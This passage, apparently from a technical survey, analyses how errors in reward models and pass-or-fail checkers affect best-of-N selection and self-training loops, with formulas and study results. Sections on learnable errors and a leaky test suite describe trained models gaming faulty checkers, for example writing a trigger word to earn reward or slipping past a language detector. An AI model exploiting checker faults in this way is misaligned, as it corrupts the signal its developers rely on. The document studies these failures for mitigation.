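The outcome depends on how much rarer an error of 4 is than an error of 3. The table shows, for four kinds of error, the probability that an answer is correct. In the first three columns, the error is independent of quality and has scale 1. In the last column, the error is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on correct answers and 2 on wrong ones.

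| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) | Gaussian, larger on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 45% | 40% |
| 4 | 92% | 48% | 36% | 5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 48% | 29% | almost 0% |

With Gaussian errors, the density falls by a larger factor with each step, so an answer with a high enough score is almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors, the density falls by the same factor with each step, so a score of 10 is no better evidence of correctness than a score of 2. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 10 is almost as likely as an error of 9, so as the score rises, the probability that the answer is correct returns toward the proposer's 25%. In the last column, that probability drops far below 25% because large errors happen mostly on wrong answers.

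Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any bounded quality. As the number of candidates N grows, the quality of the selected candidate approaches the best possible if errors are Gaussian, levels off above the average if they are Laplace, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors are Gaussian but their spread depends on quality, selection converges on the quality level where the spread is largest, which can be worse than choosing at random.

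They then simulated selection with up to 512 candidates. Quality did not decline with Gaussian or Laplace errors. Student-t errors have heavy tails, which get lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom grows. With these errors, quality declined in every setting with six degrees of freedom or fewer. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. A stronger correlation between score and quality delayed the decline but did not prevent it. In one simulation where bad candidates had the largest errors, quality declined even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

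Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had proved similar results for a filter that keeps every candidate scoring above a threshold, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If error and quality are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, the average quality of the candidates that pass returns to the proposer's average as the threshold rises. If the errors are instead sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of those candidates grows without bound.

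They also showed that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. A policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while hardly changing its distribution, by very rarely producing an extremely overrated answer. A bounded reward prevents this in reinforcement learning, which maximizes an average, but bounding the reward by squashing the scores does not help best-of-N.

### What happens with real reward models

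Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling-7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They caution that the reassuring theorems require errors to be independent of quality, which is probably not the case in practice.

For a selection loop, the shape of all the scores together is weak evidence anyway, because it does not reveal whether good or bad candidates occupy the top. Gui and colleagues therefore measure the tail excess, the average true quality of the highest-scored candidates minus the average of all candidates:

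tail excess above quantile τ = average of Q(u) for u between τ and 1, minus the average quality

A negative value means that the top candidates are worse than random ones. Computing it takes gold labels for a pool of candidates.

They applied it to the public data of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which contain 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. They paired each of 13 learned reward models with each of five tasks, for 65 pairings, and defined the tail as the top four of the 32 responses. The excess was negative in six pairings, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. The other four tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions.

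In one of the six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 points by N = 32. In three others, any selection lowered accuracy. Choosing the highest-scored of 32 answers was less accurate than taking one at random, by 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Accuracy fell even with Nemotron's 340 billion parameters. The Starling model appears to be the one whose scores had looked harmless to Kwa and colleagues.

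The study does not establish why code is different. Its pools also cannot rule out failures beyond N = 32 in the other 59 pairings, and a self-training loop may well draw more than 32 candidates.

A second experiment used up to N = 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the MATH-500 competition problems. When the reward model, Tulu-3 8B, was given both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and did not fall significantly afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The tail excess in the top 1% was +0.054 with the question and −0.031 without it.

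The obvious explanation is that the reward model needs the question, but two controls weaken it:

| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Masked question and answer | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) |
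| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 1.0 point (not significant) |

The answer-only version removed the question and also changed the usual conversation format. Masking the question but keeping that format restored a nearly normal curve, and Gui and colleagues consider the format change an important confounder. A developer can accidentally cause such a failure by passing candidates to a reward model in a layout it was not trained on.

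Tail excess was not much better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit on N would help. Each pairing's data came in two halves, which gave 130 cases. In nine of them, a limit chosen on one half clearly helped on the other. When one of these nine cases is compared with one of the rest, both drawn at random, tail excess ranks the two correctly 98.3% of the time and ranking accuracy 97.2%, a difference within the margin of error. A statistic based only on the spread of the top scores, without labels, did worse than chance at 35.5%.

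### Tail competition between right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the same failure by comparing the highest-scored correct answer with the highest-scored wrong one. Best-of-N succeeds when the correct one scores higher. Going from one candidate to two helps if pairwise accuracy is above 50%, meaning that a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, only the upper tails of the two groups' score distributions matter. As the number of candidates grows, best-of-N accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then recover, or rise and then fall.

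If both groups' scores are Gaussian, the last pattern occurs when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

With standard deviations of 1 and 2, a difference in means of 2 gives an n* of about 7, and a difference of 3 gives about 90, so small errors in the estimates can change n* a lot. n* is also only an approximate crossing point, and it ignores how often the proposer is right.

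Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. Correct answers had the higher mean score in most settings, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. They take this as a sign that selection may often go wrong, whereas Gui and colleagues found that declines were rare. The two findings are compatible because larger variance among wrong answers makes a decline inevitable only if the scores stay Gaussian far into the tail. Even then, n* may lie well beyond the 32 or 256 candidates that Gui and colleagues tested.

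Yano and colleagues' method differs in that it needs no gold labels. As candidates arrive, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores and assumes that the higher one belongs to correct answers. It stops sampling once it has at least 32 candidates, the lower distribution has the larger spread, and sampling has passed the estimated n*. With a reward model prone to declines in accuracy as N grows, this raised accuracy on the affected datasets and saved computing time. It did not help where accuracy kept rising with N. The method will mislead on problems where wrong answers score higher on average, which a self-training loop is likely to meet among its hardest prompts.

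### Remedies and what they cost

Drawing fewer candidates is the simplest remedy, and it saves computing time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the optimal win rate against the proposer's ordinary answers, provided the reward model usually orders two such answers correctly. Too large an N can still do harm, so they propose a variant whose performance guarantee does not decay as N grows. Choosing N is difficult without enough labels to see where performance peaks.

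When the tail excess was negative, Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit on N, the number of candidates. Otherwise, they kept N at 32. On the other half of the data, this gained an average of 0.85 points over always using 32 candidates, and 9.2 points in the six pairings with a negative excess.

Soft selection picks the winner at random, giving higher-ranked candidates a higher probability, so it depends less on the top-scored candidate. In the same test it gained 0.68 points on average and also 9.2 points in the six pairings. The limit on N was therefore not clearly better, but it does show which task and reward model cause the problem.

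Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty from candidates whose scores are uncertain. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. On unusual answers the network predicts the activations badly, and the prediction error becomes the penalty:

pessimistic score = reward − λ × prediction error

They trained the network on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it there, on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at each method's best N and then at N = 512:

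| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty added 9.6 points on GSM8K at N = 512. The gain was 3.3 points over a reward model used at its own best N, which is the fairer comparison for a developer who can tune N. On the two other test sets, selecting without the reward worked best, which reflects more on the reward model than on the penalty.

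The extra computation is of the same order as scoring the candidates. Some of the gain may come from ranking badly formatted answers lower, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. In an example that Yu and colleagues analyse, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so a one-line check would have caught it.

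A related approach favours candidates that resemble the others. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) adds to each candidate's reward its average similarity to the rest of the pool, multiplied by a weight. In most settings tested, the chosen candidates had a higher gold reward than those chosen by plain best-of-N. The number of comparisons grows with the square of N, so 128 candidates require 8,128 pairwise similarities. The best weight ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the dataset and reward model, though about ten gold-scored examples were enough to find a good one.

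One can also average several reward models' scores for each candidate. In the Gaussian example, averaging four scorers with independent errors cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.25. This raises the quality of the best of 16 from 1.25 to 1.58, but scoring takes four times as much compute. If the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of 0.5, four scorers raise the quality to only 1.39, and adding more cannot raise it above 1.44. Gui and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of such ensembles, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. Both groups report that ensembles reduce over-optimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues add that they do not eliminate it. We would expect some to remain if reward models trained on similar data share some of their mistakes.

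### When the winner becomes training data

In most of these experiments, the highest-scored candidate is returned to a user and the proposer stays unchanged. A bad candidate then does harm only once, and using a smaller N on the next request fixes the problem. If the proposer trains on the highest-scored candidate, the effect of that selection persists in the model, and the next round selects from candidates already shaped by it.

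The quantile formula shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose training is perfect, so that the new proposer writes answers with exactly the distribution of the old winners. Measured on the original proposer's scale, a single new candidate falls below quantile u with probability u^N. The best of N such candidates does so with probability (u^N)^N, or u^(N²). Two rounds of best-of-16 therefore select as strongly as a single round of best-of-256, and three rounds as strongly as best-of-4,096. In general,

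t rounds of best-of-N = one round of best-of-N^t

This assumes a fixed scorer. In real training, the model also imitates the selected candidates imperfectly and generalizes across prompts, so the actual selection pressure will differ. Still, a limit on N that is safe for one round may not be safe for several. In the answer-only case on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at N = 4. Four rounds at N = 4 would correspond to one round at N = 256, where accuracy was six points lower.

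Only some scoring errors carry over to the next round of training. If a judge gives the same answer different scores from one run to the next, the variation is unrelated to the answer's text, so the proposer cannot learn it. This noise makes selection less effective but does not build up over rounds. If the judge prefers long answers or confident wording, however, training on the winners makes these features more common in the next round. Averaging repeated judgments reduces the noise but does not correct these preferences.

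Building a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scored candidates selects for reward error in both directions. In the Gaussian example, the highest of 16 scores is 2.50 and the lowest is −2.50, a difference of 5, but the two candidates' true qualities differ by only 2.5. Some rejected answers are good ones that the scorer underrated.

To test training on such pairs, Jinnai and colleagues drew 128 responses per instruction from a Mistral model, paired the winner with the lowest-scored response, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Models trained on winners chosen with the similarity term got higher gold rewards than models trained on plain best-of-N winners, and both beat models trained on pairs made from only two random responses. So selecting with an imperfect reward still helped, and reducing its errors helped further. But they ran only one round,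 and their gold reward was itself a reward model.

The choice of remedy also depends on whether the selected candidate is used for training or given to a user. A training loop can drop a prompt when none of its candidates is trustworthy, while a user needs some answer. But penalizing unusual candidates may do more harm in training. The correct solution to a hard problem may be unusual, and a filter that discards it removes the example the proposer could have learned most from.

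## How a pass-or-fail filter's mistakes enter the training data

A loop that uses a checker trains on the candidates that pass, or on a random few of them. Two numbers describe the checker's mistakes. The true pass rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that pass, and the false pass rate (FPR) is the share of wrong ones that pass. The share of training data that is correct depends on both rates and on how often the proposer is right.

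### The share of survivors that are correct

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct. Of all candidates, p × TPR are correct and pass, while (1 − p) × FPR are wrong and pass. So

share of survivors that are correct = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

| Candidates correct (p) | Survivors correct, TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.1 | Survivors correct, TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
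| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 65% |

The checker in the middle column judges 90% of candidates correctly in every row, so a developer can infer little about the training data from its accuracy without also knowing p.

The share of correct training data also depends on how survivors from different prompts are combined. Suppose this checker scores 100 candidates for each of two prompts, where p is 50% for one and 2% for the other. Keeping every survivor gives about 47 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, so 76% of the data is correct. Keeping one random survivor per prompt lowers the expected share of correct answers to 53%, because the hard prompt now supplies half of the data.

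Checkers differ in which mistake they mostly make. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and find that rules for matching final answers mostly reject correct answers, unit tests mostly accept wrong programs, and language-model judges lean towards accepting. In one comparison they list, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If 20% of candidates were correct, all the answers passed by the rule-based checker would be correct, but only 38% of those passed by the language model would be.

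### Why a mostly wrong training set can still help

The effect of a round is easier to see in odds, the number of correct answers per wrong one. Dividing the correct survivors by the wrong survivors gives

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × TPR / FPR

If training is exact, so that the new proposer writes answers to each prompt in the same proportions as the survivors, a filter with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine each round. A proposer that starts at 2% correct reaches 15.5% after one round, 62% after two and 94% after three. In the first round, 84.5% of the answers in the training data are wrong, but training on them still makes the proposer nearly eight times as accurate.

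The rule applies only when the candidates that pass the filter come from the model being trained. A model that is already right 30% of the time would get worse by imitating a weaker model's passing candidates if only 15.5% of them were correct. The rule also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, which is false in an example below.

### What more candidates do when the proposer cannot solve the prompt

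On some prompts the proposer is never right, so the odds are zero and no filter can raise them. Every survivor is wrong. If each wrong answer passes independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of N passes = 1 − (1 − FPR)^N

When every candidate is wrong and the filter's FPR is 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 4% for four candidates, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256. If a loop trains on one survivor per prompt and 300 of its 1,000 prompts are beyond the proposer's ability, those 300 contribute about 12 wrong answers with four candidates per prompt and about 142 with 64. In GRPO, a wrong answer that is the only candidate to pass also gets the largest advantage.

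Requiring several candidates to pass before keeping any helps if the filter's errors are independent. With 64 candidates per prompt, three or more wrong answers pass on only about 3% of unsolvable prompts. But with a TPR of 0.9, requiring three passes also loses about a third of the prompts that the proposer solves once in twenty attempts.

False passes may instead cluster on particular prompts. If the 1% average came from a checker that accepts every answer on 1% of prompts and makes no false passes on the rest, only 1% of unsolvable prompts would contribute wrong answers, regardless of N. But requiring three passes would not exclude those answers.

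### When wrong answers die out

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask what a faulty checker does over a whole run of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Their answer depends on Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. A negative J means wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

The derivation starts from the advantage. A correct answer has an average reward of TPR and a wrong one an average reward of FPR, so their rewards differ by J on average. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the average difference in advantage J/σ. Let b be the proposer's probability of writing a wrong answer to a given prompt. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, b changes at the rate

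db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [b(1 − b)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so J alone sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, b stays where it is apart from random drift. Rad and colleagues describe this as a phase transition at J = 0. On the positive side, they argue, errors change the speed of learning and leave its end point alone, so a checker with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

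The odds rule gives the same direction as J, because TPR/FPR is above 1 exactly when J is positive, but the two differ on speed. A checker with a TPR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0 and a checker with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.7 both have a J of 0.3. In a filter-and-imitate loop, the first produces clean data, while the second multiplies the odds by only 1.43.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Each verdict is wrong at random, at a rate that depends only on whether the answer is correct.
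- Training takes small steps on fresh candidates from the current proposer.
- The proposer sometimes writes a correct answer at the start.
- No KL penalty holds the proposer near its original state. With such a penalty and a positive J, the share of wrong answers falls below the reference model's level but settles above zero.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

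| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every row. The claim about the end point has less support. No run with errors had caught up with the clean run when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether any would have with more training.

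In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false rejections. The formula suggests this is because false passes produce a larger σ. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.44 when the checker's only errors are false passes and 0.19 when they are false rejections. Predicted speed is proportional to J/σ, so it is about 2.3 times higher with false rejections, assuming every problem has the average success rate.

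Other experiments with random errors fit the theory only loosely. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was then 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

### A wrong answer that always passes

J averages over all wrong answers, and that average can hide the one that matters. Suppose a proposer's answers to a prompt fall into three kinds:

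- 20% are correct, and each passes with probability 0.9.
- 1% are a particular wrong answer that always passes.
- 79% are other wrong answers, which always fail.

One in 80 wrong answers passes, so the FPR is 0.0125 and J is 0.8875, which is excellent by this measure. The first round removes the 79%, leaving 18 correct answers for every always-passing error, and accuracy rises from 20% to 94.7%. The checker has not changed, but every wrong answer the proposer now writes is of the kind that always passes, so the FPR is 1 and J is −0.1.

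From here on, correct answers lose a tenth of their number in each round and the error loses nothing, so the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per round:

| Rounds of exact refitting | Answers correct | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| 20 | 70.9% | 92.9% |
| 29 | 48.5% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 9.3% | 99.1% |

After 29 rounds, answers with the error outnumber correct answers. The measured pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving. GRPO would also push the model in the wrong direction from the second round onward. More than half of its groups of eight would contain a rejected answer, and every rejected answer would be correct.

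This means that a J measured before training can be out of date after one round. It is consistent with the theory of Rad and colleagues, who note that if the error rates change, the equation gives the direction at a given moment.

The takeover depends on why the checker rejects correct answers. In the example it rejects them at random, as a program with an unreliable time limit might. If it instead always rejected one format, used in a tenth of the correct answers, the first round would remove that format. The remaining correct answers would then always pass, and the ratio would stay at 18 to 1. With random rejections at a rate of 1% instead of 10%, the takeover would need 299 rounds. Reducing random rejections can therefore protect a loop against false passes that it cannot detect.

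### Errors that the proposer can learn to trigger

The figure of 29 rounds comes from treating each prompt as a separate contest between fixed answers. A neural network also learns habits that carry over from one prompt to another, which can make the takeover much faster.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built checkers with known faults and used them to train two small models to add decimal numbers. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors delayed learning, as the theory predicts, but consistent false passes did more lasting damage. When one checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every answer passed, the advantages carried little information, and accuracy stopped improving.

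Two other checkers each accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below the clean result. The model trained with the "python" checker wrote code-like text and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

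The speed probably comes from how often each behavior was rewarded. At the start, careful arithmetic earned a reward on about a fifth of the problems, while writing "python" earned one on all of them, so every prompt reinforced the same habit. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by their conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the word would get from a correct checker. Frequent patterns with a negative value led to collapse, and frequent patterns with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value became rarer and did no harm, because correct rewards pushed the model away from them before it could exploit them.

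When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers, so that it lay only above or only below the true value, the initial false positive rate fell but the results got worse. The one-sided range seems to have taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. Consistent false rejections were much less harmful. One checker rejected everything written in English, the language of nearly all the models' output. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but later.

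These faults were artificial and the task was simple, but they separate two things that J combines: how often a checker errs and whether the proposer can learn to produce the error on demand.

### What a leaky test suite did in training

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how the mistakes in an ordinary test suite affect training. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and success criteria before the data existed. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the additional tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps.

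Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher under the original tests. The models trained on those tests finished 0.20 points behind (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) on 292 tasks kept out of training and scored by additional tests. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests didn't grow during training. It also didn't grow over 800 steps in two further model families, though a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of them.

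The false-pass rate differed sharply between tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and marked a task as leaky if any of them passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the 77 leaky tasks were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. An audit of all 2,821 false passes found that 47.6% contained real bugs (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5). Most of the rest came from faults in the additional tests, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs. The share with real bugs was 68.8% under the first version of the audit rules, so it depends heavily on how carefully someone inspects the false passes.

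Zhang looked at tasks where every passing sample from the untrained model had been a false pass. Among the groups on these tasks in which some programs passed and others failed, only 14.9% contained even one correct program, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks. Because most of these groups had no correct program to reward, GRPO was moving the model towards wrong programs on these tasks while the model improved on most others.

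Unlike in the worked example, the false passes did not take over. Zhang points out that J was positive for the suite as a whole, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts no amplification. But the theory also predicts a decline, and in two of three model families the share of false passes stayed flat. The worked example fits this result better. Unit tests give the same program the same verdict every time, so correct programs that pass once keep passing, and errors do not displace them. If the TPR in the example were 1, the always-passing error would make up 4.8% of the survivors in every round.

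The false passes also had no common trigger for the models to learn. In the largest group of recurring false passes, all 55 programs with real bugs differed from one another, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Training appears to have selected existing mistakes without teaching the models a general way to pass the tests with incorrect programs.

Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and short runs. A stronger proposer might find a trigger that these models could not. On held-out tasks marked as leaky, the first model lost 1.60 points when trained on the original tests, but that analysis was exploratory and a second model family showed the opposite. Sixteen samples per task were enough to predict where false passes would occur (rank correlation 0.80), and repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half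 of those passes.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows the TPR and FPR, from gold labels for instance, the reward can be made right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do it. The backward correction replaces the checker's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with

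corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the corrected reward is 1.125 for a pass and −0.125 for a fail. The reward for a correct answer then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and the reward for a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. The correction divides by J (TPR − FPR), which is small for a weak checker, so the corrected rewards become very noisy. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a pass would become 5.5 and a fail −4.5.

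The forward correction needs only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, 1 − TPR. It multiplies the update for a passing answer by 1 − TPR and the update for a failing answer by −TPR. In the first example, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is 0 for a correct answer and −0.8, or −J, for a wrong one. The update therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers on average, which raises the probability of correct ones because probabilities sum to 1.

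Neither method identifies which passes are false, so a filter that keeps all passing answers keeps the same ones after either correction. Ordinary GRPO cancels the backward correction because it gives the corrected rewards of 1.125 and −0.125 the same advantages as the original 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections after computing the advantages.

In one test, a simulated checker passed 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format, which violates the assumption of constant error rates. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Training on uncorrected rewards lowered the average to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

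The correction does not work against the error that always passes. With the initial rates in that example, a pass is worth about 1.11 and a fail about −0.01. Correct answers earn 1 on average, but the error earns 1.11 every time, so it is still rewarded more. Gupta and Joshi report a similar failure in training, where the forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes. None of the studies they survey tested either method against errors that the proposer can exploit. In those cases the loop needs new information about individual answers.

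### Appeals to a second checker

One source of such information is a second checker that looks only at rejected answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected on a large mathematics dataset. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. Most of the false rejections came from words in the answer, formatting or notation. (The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not the rate at which the checker rejects correct ones.)

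Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for about half of the prompts, but according to language-model labels, only 35% had none. The other prompts gave GRPO no signal only because the checker rejected their correct answers. Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to review rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV raised average results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

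Cai and colleagues tested appeals in two ways, with TinyV as the second checker. The first method reversed a rejection when TinyV marked the answer correct. The second used the reversals to estimate how often the rule rejects correct answers, and then applied the forward correction. This estimate requires rechecking only a random sample of the rejections. Suppose 400 answers pass and 600 fail, and the second checker reverses 10 of 60 sampled failures. That suggests 100 false rejections among the 600. Assuming every answer that passed is correct, the rule rejects about 100 of 500 correct answers, or 20%.

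Average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Untrained | Rule alone | Language-model judge alone | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

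The combination beat the rule alone on every model, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without the correction did worse than the rule on three of the four models, which conflicts with the gains for TinyV above.

False passes from the second checker are one possible reason. Suppose the rule has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0, and the second checker passes 90% of the correct answers it reviews and 5% of the wrong ones. Appeals raise the TPR to 0.99 and the FPR to 0.05, so J improves from 0.90 to 0.94. But the share of survivors that are correct drops from 100% to 83% if 20% of candidates are correct, and to 29% if only 2% are. The second checker may therefore well make a loop that imitates its survivors worse, despite the higher J.

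The reliability of the second checker's reinstatements depends on how many of the rejected answers are correct. If 38.5% are, as in Xu's data, about 92% of the answers it reinstates are correct. In the example with 20% correct candidates, only 2.4% of the rejected answers are correct, so only 31% of the reinstated ones are. The tradeoff is hardest on prompts where the first checker has rejected every answer. A second check can recover a correct answer that the proposer rarely finds, but on a prompt that the proposer cannot solve, it can only add a wrong one.

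## Rewards computed from the model's own answers

When prompts have no answer key or test suite, a self-training loop can compute the reward from the candidates themselves, usually by treating the most common answer as a pseudo-label and rewarding every candidate that matches it.

Voting works when correct answers agree and wrong ones scatter. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives each wrong answer less than 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win a vote among ten answers, even though any single answer is more likely to be wrong than right. But if one mistake is more common than the correct answer, the mistake will usually win, and drawing more answers makes that more likely.

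If training on the votes works perfectly, the model then gives the winning answer every time. Its accuracy on those questions rises to the accuracy of the vote and stops there, because all its answers agree in the next round. Further progress has to come from new questions or from skills that carry over between questions.

### How R-Zero writes and labels its own questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the model supply the questions too. They start with two copies of one base model. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers them. A round has four steps:

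1. GRPO trains the challenger for five steps to write questions on which the solver's answers disagree.
2. The challenger writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A filter keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO trains the solver for 15 steps on the remaining questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

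The challenger's reward for a question is

uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

where p is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label. The reward is 1 when five answers match and 0 when all ten do. Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch.

R-Zero bases this reward on theory which suggests that a model learns most from tasks it solves half the time. The theory defines p as the chance of a correct answer. R-Zero calls its p the solver's empirical accuracy, but it measures only agreement among the solver's answers. If five of ten answers match, the solver may be right half the time and make scattered mistakes otherwise. It may also be making the same mistake half the time, or the question may be ambiguous and five answers happen to follow the same reading. The question earns the full reward in all three cases, so training pushes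 the challenger towards ambiguous questions as strongly as towards hard ones.

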